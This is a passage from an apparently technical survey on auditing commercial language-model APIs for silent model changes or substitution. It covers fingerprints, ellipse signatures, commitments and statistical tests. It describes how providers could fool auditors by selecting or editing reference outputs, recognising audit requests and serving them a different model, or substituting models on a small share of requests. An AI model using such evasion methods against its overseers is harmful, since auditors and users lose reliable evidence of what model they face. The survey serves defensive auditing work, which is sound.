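Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, they found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none in almost 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock. They also found none for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. An auditor therefore can't be sure the method will work on a given service. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because the first token she can see may not be the first the model wrote.

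They then monitored 53 of the 93 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this standard. One of the changes was Together AI's announced replacement of a Mistral model. Two others, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, involved a DeepSeek model that Together had replaced a few days earlier, so those companies may have made a similar swap.

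Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. This doesn't show that changes have become more common, because the second study lasted less than a month, used a different detection rule and concentrated on cheap endpoints.

B3IT also detects change but does not establish identity. Its prompts are specific to one model. A border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times the usual odds on an endpoint serving a different model. The evaluator has to find her border inputs in March, while the audited model is still available, and search again after every change.

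She should also record the exact temperature. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that the number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit as the temperature approached zero, but for many services the number was different at exactly zero. The team could not explain this, though some software may treat zero as a special case.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. Its system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests every few hours, converts the first token of each answer into a vector and measures how far the vectors have moved from the baseline. In tests on a self-hosted model, it detected changes in model family, version, inference software and quantization at the first opportunity, with no false alarms. A drop in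 temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds to detect.

In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail. The company confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the evaluator would have had no reason to withdraw her findings.

### Ellipse signatures

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that the final layer of nearly all modern language models also leaves an identifying mark on the model's log-probabilities.

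The earlier layers of a model turn the text so far into a vector of d numbers. A normalization step rescales this vector to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The final layers then convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W(γ ⊙ x + β)

Here x is the normalized vector, which we can take to have length 1. The vector γ stretches each coordinate by its own factor, β shifts the result, and the matrix W turns it into the list of scores z. Stretching a sphere produces an ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues call an ellipse. The scores for any prompt therefore lie on the model's own ellipse.

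To check an output, a verifier reverses these steps and measures the length of the resulting vector. Suppose a toy model has two coordinates, γ is (3, 1), β is zero and W changes nothing. The normalized vector (0.8, 0.6) has length 1 and produces the scores (2.4, 0.6). Dividing these scores by 3 and 1 gives back a vector of length 1, so they pass the check. The scores (2.4, 0.8) would give (0.8, 0.8), which has length 1.13, so this model could not have produced them.

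An API returns log-probabilities, which differ from scores only by a constant that the verifier removes by subtracting the average. She needs W, γ and β, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. Finlayson and colleagues tried the check on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2. Outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

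An outsider who wants to forge the signature must first work out the ellipse. She collects d full outputs to learn how the ellipse sits within the space of all possible scores. Then she collects about d²/2 further outputs and fits an ellipse to them. The number of API queries grows slightly faster than d³. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at September 2025 prices:

| Model | d | Outputs needed | API cost |
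|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002, a small OpenAI model | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Fitting the ellipse is harder still, because the time grows with d⁶. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with one million parameters, where d was 64, and timed the fitting step for values of d up to 256. A typical model with seven or eight billion parameters has a d of 4,096, which is 16 times as large as 256, so the fit would take about 17 million times as long. If it took a minute at 256, it would take about 32 years at 4,096. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate to thousands of years, but warn that this is only a rough guide.

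Known extraction methods work for tiny models but are already impractical at a few billion parameters. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, so Finlayson and colleagues call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable.

### What the ellipse identifies

Unlike change detectors, the signature establishes identity, but only of the final layers. If a developer retrains the earlier layers and leaves W, γ and β alone, every output will still lie on the same ellipse. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, makes a similar point about a simpler signature based on the same final matrix. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

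This gap matters because partial retraining is common. The LoRA copies in TinyChange, for example, differ from the originals only in their attention layers, so they would pass the ellipse check. Quantized models would usually pass too, since providers generally leave the final matrix at full precision. A developer could train a model to refuse fewer dangerous requests without changing its signature.

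The signature also does not protect the auditor from the developer, who knows the final layers and can attach them to another model. It works like a message authentication code, in which the same secret key both signs and verifies. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that requires developers to give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user then sued over a harmful output and the developer denied producing it, the third party could check the log-probabilities against the ellipse. A match would be good evidence that the user had not forged the output, as long as the user had no access to the ellipse.

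Even then, someone could save genuine log-probabilities from different conversations and assemble them into an answer the model never gave. One defense is a record of every output the provider has produced. Another is software that reconstructs the preceding text from the log-probabilities, which can reveal that the pieces don't belong together.

The evaluator would also struggle to use the signature through an ordinary API. She can't extract the ellipse of a large model, so the developer would have to give the final-layer parameters to her or to a third party in March. She could at least confirm that her March outputs lie on that ellipse. To check a new output, she needs the log-probabilities of at least d tokens, but most APIs that return log-probabilities give 20 or fewer. The 2024 study estimated that reconstructing one full output from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 800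 calls, and would be possible only if the API let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens.

The simpler signature in the 2024 study is easier to obtain because it records only the flat d-dimensional space that contains the ellipse. An auditor can extract it herself, at an estimated cost of $2,724 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But anyone else can extract it too, and then produce fake outputs that fit it.

### Shared fingerprint libraries

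An auditor who took no baseline in March may be able to use someone else's. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) published fingerprints of 165 models, collected through OpenRouter in July 2026. Each fingerprint comes from ten simple requests, such as naming a random color or flipping a coin, each written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner sent most models each of these 40 prompts 30 times and recorded the one-word answers. The whole collection cost $34.44.

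Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 usually returned 47, Llama 3.3 usually returned 53, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time.

Bruckner compares two fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the prompts. For answer distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

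where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. For services that say "yes" 70% and 50% of the time, it is about 0.03. Two halves of the same model's answers typically had a divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.46 for different models.

Unlike the change detectors, this method is meant to establish a model's identity. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error were equally common, it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight prompts instead of 40, the error rate rose to 10.6%. Most of the impostors were unrelated models, and a close relative would be harder to catch. The method named a model's family correctly only 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing.

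It also got worse when the reference came from a different provider, with the AUC falling from 0.971 to 0.880. The typical divergence between two providers of the same model was 0.23. For 10 of 34 pairs of providers, the two versions of what was supposedly the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have been serving a different model, but different software or precision could have the same effect.

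Still, a library can reveal unexpected similarities between models. Answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those from an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and does not allege fraud.

The evaluator would most like to know whether an unchanged model keeps the same fingerprint for six months. Bruckner set out to test stability over time but has evidence only for a short period. The two halves of each fingerprint came from alternating requests in the same collection, so they mainly show that the measurement is repeatable. Bruckner acknowledges that the study did not measure drift over several months and says that users must refresh their references. But if the evaluator replaces the July fingerprint with a new one in September, she can no longer compare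 later results with the July model.

A library entry also doesn't identify a fixed model if the provider can point the model's name to updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Bruckner excludes these names from the library, along with models whose reasoning users can't switch off. The second exclusion leaves out some of the closed models that an auditor is most likely to test.

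Anyone who builds a library should test it on models not used to design it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried a fingerprint that takes even less effort to collect, the number of input tokens a service reports for a fixed set of texts. After calibration on known pairs of endpoints, this fingerprint failed to distinguish model families on new ones. The count also includes any hidden system prompt, and two models from the same family may split text into tokens differently.

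Bruckner's published data include the raw answers and the time of each request, so the evaluator could send the same prompts in September and compare the new answers with those from July. A match would suggest that the service still runs a model like the one it ran in July. The evaluator would still need evidence from March to connect that model to her audit.

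## Reference outputs supplied by the provider

An evaluator who saved too few of the model's outputs in March can ask the developer for more. The developer may still have logs of the model's answers, transcripts from its own evaluations, or a copy of the March weights. Any of these could give her a much larger reference than she could have collected herself. With the weights, the developer could also run her new prompts on the March model, including a jailbreak that nobody knew about until August.

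When the developer supplies the reference outputs, it controls both sides of the comparison. If the September service matches the reference, the evaluator learns only that two sets of outputs from the same developer agree, and both could have come from a model other than the one she audited.

If the developer is honest, the comparison is still useful for finding mistakes such as a misconfigured server. The auditor can also ask the developer to sign a statement that the outputs came from the March weights, so that a regulator has grounds to act if the statement is false. If the developer wants to hide a change, the auditor needs defenses against a doctored reference.

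### Selecting, editing and replacing outputs

A developer can mislead an auditor with genuine outputs by choosing which ones to hand over. In the earlier yes/no example, the audited model answered "yes" 70% of the time and the service 50%. Suppose the developer runs the audited model many times, keeps every "no" and discards four of every seven "yes" answers at random. About 60% of the answers remain, and half of them are "yes", the same proportion as the service.

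If the developer samples answers from the audited model's distribution P and keeps each answer y with a probability proportional to Q(y) / P(y), the remaining answers follow the service's distribution Q, even though the audited model wrote all of them. This works only if the audited model can produce every answer the service can. With long answers, the developer would have to discard a huge number of drafts to match the whole distribution, but it only has to match what the auditor measures, such as the refusal rate. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) concluded in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* that a dataset selected in bad faith can look representative and still mislead.

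A two-sample test detects selection only if the selected outputs no longer match the service's. Suppose the developer removes every harmful answer from the reference but doesn't change the service, which gives 25 harmful answers in 250. The test will reject, but the evaluator can't tell whether someone filtered the reference or the service got worse.

Editing means changing the text of an answer, for example by replacing a dangerous passage with a refusal. Edits that change the format of every answer are easy to detect, but careful edits to a few answers would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Someone with the weights is more likely to find them, because the model may assign the edited passage a very low probability. That check doesn't work against selection, because every selected answer is genuine.

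The easiest way for the developer to deceive the evaluator is to generate the reference with the replacement model that now runs the service. A two-sample test can't detect this at any sample size. The evaluator could ask the developer to include her March prompts, then compare the new outputs with her own transcripts, but this fails if the developer recognizes those prompts and uses the old model for them.

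### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025, Meta publicized a rating for a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one whose weights the public could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena (now called Arena), a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version".

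According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many people soon commented that the model on LMArena behaved very differently from the one at other providers, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a custom model optimized for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

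A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge's report, archived in the AI Incident Database, adds that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. However, LMSYS (2024), the leaderboard's original organizer, had published a policy limiting the leaderboard to models that third parties could access. Yann LeCun later said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

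Meta also had many versions to choose from. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before the release. A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. The size of this effect is disputed. Arena, in *Our response*, estimates it at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

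Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants an early public listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Scores from before the release stay preliminary until enough new votes come in. These votes measure the public version, so they don't depend on the developer's honesty as the written confirmation does.

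Anyone could download the released Maverick and compare it with the LMArena entry. If Meta had kept the weights closed, outsiders could have compared the entry only with whatever Meta's public service was running.

### Adding a second source

Much of the research on deceptive audit data concerns fairness audits of classifiers, which return a decision such as "accept" or "reject". In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues briefly argue that an auditor with a single source can't detect such deception.

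A company answers the auditor's queries through an interface it controls, and it knows both the queries and the standard it has to meet. If its real system meets the standard, it answers honestly. If not, it finds a set of answers that would meet the standard and returns those. The auditor sees satisfactory answers either way. (If no set of answers could meet the standard, even an honest company would fail, and the audit would be pointless.)

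The argument also applies to generated text. If the reference only has to resemble the service, the developer can always meet that standard by sampling the reference from the service.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore add a second source that the company can't manipulate, such as the decisions that ordinary users see. The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In their example, a hiring company's audit interface lists each applicant's gender, while the public site shows only names. The auditor guesses gender from the end of the first name, which works for 94.2% of French names, so even an honest company will produce about 7 mismatches in 127 records. The auditor flags the company only if she finds more than about 12 mismatches.

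If the company has altered a share γ of its answers and the auditor's guesses are right with probability p, the share of mismatches becomes

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The first term covers altered answers that she matches correctly, and the second covers honest answers that she matches wrongly.

The test used a model trained to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model gave women a positive prediction only 24% as often as men, and the audit required at least 80%. The simulated company could pass by changing 32% of the women's negative predictions to positive ones. The audit reportedly had a 70% chance of detecting this when it used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, and a 100% chance when it used about 340, though each cross-check left one fewer query for measuring fairness.

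The 70% doesn't quite fit the formula. A γ of 32% implies about 43 mismatches in 127 records, which the auditor would almost certainly notice. Perhaps the company changed answers only for women, and so altered much less than 32% of all records.

The auditor also has to estimate p without the company's help. If the company convinces her that honest records often mismatch, she will raise the threshold until the manipulation falls below it. An auditor of a language model faces the same danger when a developer attributes the difference between its reference outputs and other evidence to filters or a hidden prompt. If she widens her tolerance on the developer's word, the developer can get one wide enough to hide a new model.

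An unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the evaluator has to compare rates or distributions rather than count individual mismatches. Her second source must also date from March. She could use transcripts that other customers saved at the time, or public chat logs, provided she knows which model and settings produced them. If they conflict with the developer's reference, something is wrong with one of the two, and she can ask for an explanation.

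### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly what honest answers should look like. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge the auditor's prior and define it as the set of models she could reasonably expect to find. They prove that the prior is useless if the company knows it and at least one model in the set would pass the audit, because the company can then imitate that model and appear both fair and honest.

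An auditor can use a private set of examples with correct labels and flag the company if its answers to them contain too many errors. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually turn some correct answers into errors, which may push it over the limit.

The chance of detection depends on the distance δ between the correct labels and the nearest set of perfectly fair answers, relative to the error tolerance τ. The chance is zero if the correct labels are already perfectly fair (δ = 0) and rises to one if δ equals τ. These results assume that the auditor considers all models within her tolerance equally likely.

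Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this on models that predicted employment from census data or recognized features in photographs of celebrities. A company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the auditor's private set grew from 100 to 5,000 examples, the gap a company could hide fell to zero for a model that recognized smiles. That task is easy, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, a company could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor used the largest private set.

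For text, the approach works only where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Suppose the audited model solved 80% of a private set of problems in March, but the developer's reference outputs are correct on only 60%. With a few hundred problems, that would be strong evidence that the reference came from another model or from different settings. But a replacement model could be equally good at mathematics and refuse fewer dangerous requests. People often disagree about whether a refusal is appropriate, and even a set of correct labels would not show how often the March model refused, which is the finding in question.

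The evaluator's own March transcripts are a better prior because they come from the model itself. She could have kept some of them private by collecting them through an ordinary account that the developer didn't connect with the audit.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

A company that knows the auditor's questions can fix the answers to those questions and leave the rest unchanged. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

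Very few changes can be enough. In a fairness audit with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. Auditors can guard against this with *canaries*, queries whose honest answers they already know. If the company changes m of n answers, k canaries catch it with probability

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognize a canary. With two changes in 400 answers, five canaries and q = 0.8, the probability is only 2%.

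Godinot and colleagues hide the questions among many others to force a dishonest company to make more changes. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate queries. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest. The auditor then retrieves a random sample through *private information retrieval*, which lets her look up database entries without revealing which ones. She can verify that they come from the committed database. Each lookup took about 0.12 seconds with a one-gigabyte database.

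Godinot and colleagues calculated how often 50 canaries would catch a company hiding half of the racial disparity in a model that predicts reoffending. In an ordinary audit, the company would have to change at least 39 of 1,389 answers, and the canaries would catch it 68% of the time. With the hidden sample, the researchers assumed it would change 156 of 2,778 candidate answers, which raised detection to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset where one group was very small, 50 canaries would catch the company only 1.5% of the time in the ordinary audit and 2.8% with the hidden sample.

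The improvement depends on how cautious the company is. Making all 156 changes would remove the whole disparity, which gives the company a safety margin because it can't predict the auditor's sample. If it removed only half the disparity, it would change the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit, and the canaries would be no more likely to catch it. But it would fail the fairness test about half the time, depending on the sample.

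A language model's developer could commit to its answers to 10,000 prompts, then let the evaluator retrieve 250 without revealing which ones. This would prevent the developer from changing answers later or editing only those she samples. But it could still use the replacement model to answer all 10,000 prompts. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a company can still manipulate answers across the whole candidate set.

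Canaries are also less decisive for text, because few prompts have one known answer. The evaluator could use prompts that the March model refused 20 times out of 20. A single compliant answer would be only weak evidence against the reference, since the March model may still comply with such a prompt up to about 14% of the time. If half the canaries got compliant answers, she would have good reason to doubt the reference.

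### Committing before the challenge

The evaluator can get much better evidence if the developer commits to a model before seeing her questions and someone else checks the outputs. The procedure has four steps.

| Step | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer commits to the weights and settings | Choosing a model to suit the questions | Whether these are the audited weights |
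| The auditor reveals random prompts and seeds | Preparing answers in advance | Whether the developer runs the committed model |
| The developer returns every output and commits to the full list | Dropping or editing answers later | Whether the outputs were genuine to begin with |
| A trusted party recomputes a random subset | Large-scale selection, editing or replacement | Rare changes, and the honesty of the trusted party |

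The provider can publish a hash of the weights, along with a record of the sampling settings, system prompt and software. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, the provider publishes such a hash when it deploys a model, without revealing the weights.

A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. Once the weights, settings, prompt and seed are fixed, only one answer is correct, apart from rounding differences. The developer can no longer draw ten answers and hand over the best, because only one answer matches the seed.

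A weaker check would not detect a provider selecting which outputs to supply. Some methods record the model's internal activations as it generates an answer and compare them with those from a later run on the same text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a match shows only that the answer is consistent with the model, not that the model's sampling procedure produced it.

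*DiFR* (2025) checks outputs against a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed. It allows for small rounding differences, but could still distinguish a 4-bit copy from the correct model almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999). The provider has to supply only the output tokens, but whoever runs the check must have the weights.

The developer must return an output for every prompt, and the auditor should count missing ones as failures. Otherwise the developer could withhold an answer it disliked and blame a server error. No one should choose which outputs to recompute until the developer has committed to the full list. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking models that run on other people's computers, selects the items only after all the commitments are public. It uses a verifiable random function, whose output nobody can predict but anyone can check.

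If the developer has altered 10 of 250 outputs, recomputing 50 at random has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If it has altered only one, the chance is 20%. The auditor can raise this to 100% by having the trusted party recompute everything, but then she might as well get the whole reference from that party.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies the same idea within a single run of a model, using cryptographic proofs instead of a trusted party. The provider seals a record of the computation before learning which parts it must prove. In a test on a model with 70 billion parameters, the provider had to prove the first and last of 163 parts and three others chosen at random. If one of the other 161 parts was faulty, the chance of selecting it was 3 in 161, or about 2%. If the provider cheated in one of those 161 parts in every run, it would take about 37 runs to have an even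 chance of catching it.

Even if every recomputed output is correct, the developer may have committed to the wrong weights. To guard against this, the evaluator can ask for the commitment during the March audit and record the seed of every audit request. The trusted party can then recompute some of the transcripts behind her findings. If the committed weights reproduce them, she has strong evidence that she audited those weights, and that any reference outputs they generate later come from the same model.

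If she recorded no seeds in March, the trusted party can still check whether her transcripts have typical probabilities under the committed weights. This check would detect a very different model, but might miss a closely related one.

The recomputed outputs show only how the March model behaves, so the auditor still has to compare them with the September service's outputs. *IMMACULATE* proposes a more direct check, in which the auditor sends queries that look like an ordinary user's, reveals her identity after receiving the answers, and demands proof that the committed model generated them.

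## When a provider may treat auditors differently from users

Even if the evaluator has a perfect reference, with thousands of answers that certainly came from the March model under the right settings, she still has to sample the service in September by sending it requests herself. If the provider can tell her requests from everyone else's, it can answer them with a different model, and her sample will not show what the public receives.

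### Why no test detects perfect switching

Imagine that the provider sends every audit request to the audited model, whose output distribution is P, and every other request to a substitute. The reference sample X comes from P, and so does the evaluator's sample of the service, Y. For any test she might use,

power = Pr(the test flags X and Y, when both come from P)

false-alarm rate = Pr(the test flags X and Y, when both come from P)

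The right-hand sides are identical, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags this provider 5% of the time, whether the auditor collects 250 answers or 250 million. The proof doesn't depend on how the test works, so a better kernel, a betting test or log-probabilities would not help. An equivalence test would do harm, because with enough answers it would wrongly certify the service.

### When a substitute answers only some requests

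In practice a provider may recognize only some audit requests, or may substitute a cheaper model on a random fraction of all requests. Let r be the fraction of the evaluator's requests that go to a substitute with output distribution S. If the choice is random, her sample of the service comes from

Q = (1 − r)P + rS

For every answer y, the gap between the reference and the service is then

P(y) − Q(y) = r × (P(y) − S(y))

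The squared MMD multiplies these gaps together in pairs, weighted by the kernel, so each term contains r twice. The result has the same form as for Anthropic's faulty servers:

MMD²(P, Q) = r² × MMD²(P, S)

The random error in the estimated squared MMD shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers in each sample. To keep the squared MMD above this error, n has to grow as 1/r², where r is the fraction of answers substituted. Detecting 10% substitution therefore takes about 100 times as many answers as detecting a complete replacement.

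In the yes/no example, the audited model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the substitute 50%. If the substitute handles 10% of requests, the service answers "yes" 68% of the time, and the squared MMD falls from 0.08 under full substitution to 0.0008. To detect the change 80% of the time, the evaluator would need about 8,400 answers from each side instead of about 90.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues evaluated the MMD test and other methods against deliberate model substitution. They found that a provider can evade detection by randomizing which requests go to the substitute model. They treat low substitution rates as a reason to use trusted hardware, though the provider would have to agree to use it.

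The fraction r describes only the evaluator's requests, and the fraction for users may be much higher. Suppose a provider gives every user the substitute but recognizes 90% of audit requests and answers those with the advertised model. The evaluator then gets the same sample as from a provider that substitutes 10% of everybody's requests.

### When fewer answers are enough

The 1/r² rule assumes that the evidence is a small shift in common answers. If the substitute often gives answers that the audited model almost never gives, even one of them is strong evidence. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such an answer a tell. If a fraction q of the substitute's answers are tells, the chance of seeing at least one in m answers is at least

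1 − (1 − rq)ᵐ

and the number of answers needed grows only as 1/r. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are tells. Five answers would expose a complete replacement 97% of the time, and about 60 would expose 10% substitution 95% of the time. That is 12 times as many answers instead of 100.

This works only if the audited model itself almost never produces a tell. The false-alarm rate over 60 answers stays below 5% only if fewer than about 1 in 1,200 of the model's answers contain a tell. To establish that with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need about 3,600 reference answers without a single tell, so an archive of 250 is too small.

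Their method, IRIS, prompts models for random digits and similar strings, and relies on the same kind of bias as Bruckner's fingerprints. They simulated partial substitution with real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. For a typical pair of models, about 64 answers were enough to distinguish 5% substitution from honest service, and about 8 were enough for 40%. In a stricter test that fixed the false-alarm rate in advance, 80 answers detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest audits. These power figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs, including close relatives whose answers were too similar. A developer who quietly replaces a model is likely to choose a close relative, so the 1/r² rule may well apply after all.

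*SLICE* (2026) also uses requests for random output to detect partial substitution and estimate its extent. The most common replies from the two models it tested barely overlapped, so a single reply was strong evidence of which model had answered. The experiment used 28,000 replies per model and prompt, far more than most auditors would save.

A reseller that substitutes models to save money is unlikely to do so very rarely, because replacing 1% of requests saves at most 1% of the bill. *IMMACULATE* accordingly assumes that a dishonest server misbehaves on at least 10% of queries. At that rate, if the auditor could check individual answers conclusively, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of including a bad one. A developer hiding a dangerous change has different motives and might settle for a much lower rate.

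### The rank-based uniformity test

An auditor who sends the same prompt many times produces a pattern of requests that ordinary users rarely do. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) reports high detection rates with five prompts and stored reference answers, but each audit takes 250 requests, an average of 50 per prompt. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the service.

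1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sends each one to the service once.
2. She draws 100 answers to each prompt from her own copy of the claimed model.
3. She scores every answer by its average log-rank. For each token, she finds its position in the claimed model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm and averages over the answer. An answer made entirely of first choices scores 0. If one token in four was the third choice, the score is (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27.
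4. For each prompt, she finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers. If L reference answers score lower and E tie, the rank is u = (L + V × E)/100, where V is a random number between 0 and 1.
5. She tests whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they approximately should be if the service runs the claimed model.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n ranks sorted from smallest to largest, it is

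ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − uᵢ)²

Suppose there are only four prompts. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are almost evenly spaced, and ω² is 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give an ω² of 0.61, which is large enough to reject at the 5% level. In the second case, the service's answers contain more unlikely tokens than the claimed model's usually do.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the Hamming MMD test, allowing each test 100 requests to the service. The MMD test used ten answers to each of ten prompts. The table shows each test's power averaged over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05. A test that always detected substitution above some rate and never below it would score one minus that rate, so 0.89 roughly corresponds to reliable detection when at least 11% of answers are substituted.

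| Substitute | Rank-based test | Hamming MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Same model with a hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |
| 4-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| 4-bit Gemma-2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| 8-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 8-bit Gemma-2 9B | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was also better at detecting fine-tuning on 500 examples, and detected it within the first of five passes through the data. On programming prompts, however, its score for the 4-bit Gemma fell to 0.136, below the MMD test's 0.170.

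Part of its advantage comes from using 10,000 reference answers and the claimed model's token probabilities, neither of which the MMD test had. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with the same information did nearly as well on the jailbreak prompts but much worse on quantized models, scoring 0.017 on the 4-bit Gemma. That test pools the scores from all prompts, so differences between prompts can hide a small change in the model. Ranking each answer only against other answers to the same prompt avoids this.

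The WildChat prompts look ordinary, but they are public, so a provider could recognize them. Zhu and colleagues also did not evaluate the test against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

For a closed model, the evaluator would need a trusted sampler to run this test. She can run a weaker version without one if she saved ten answers to each of 100 prompts in March. In September, she sends each prompt once, scores all eleven answers on a property of the text, such as length or a classifier's output, and ranks the new answer among the old ones. If nothing has changed, the formula from LINEUP, the test for resold chat services, gives exactly uniform ranks.

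### Making audit requests hard to recognize

*Trust from afar*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the trusted reference and counted the queries needed to detect altered versions. Some of these were fine-tuned or compressed, some contained a backdoor, and some adapted to the test. The kind of prompt mattered more than the kind of alteration. One version that switched models passed tests made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge that mixed different kinds of prompts detected it. The query counts may not hold for modern services, which are far larger, but the result is a good reason to mix different kinds of prompts.

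*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate prompts that are both ordinary and informative. The auditor asks the reference model for obscure facts with numerical answers and keeps the questions that it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. The auditor then sends those questions to the service and counts the answers that differ from the reference model's. In one comparison, models repeated their own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

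This method detected all 155 replacements by models in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 honest audits. To test partial substitution, Fang and colleagues replayed stored answers from eight pairs of models. With two rounds of questions, power reached 95% at substitution rates of 15% to 34% for budget models and 22% to 55% for models of a similar class. IRIS did worse in their tests when the service used different system prompts and temperatures, with 6 false alarms in 30 honest trials and 12 misses in 60.

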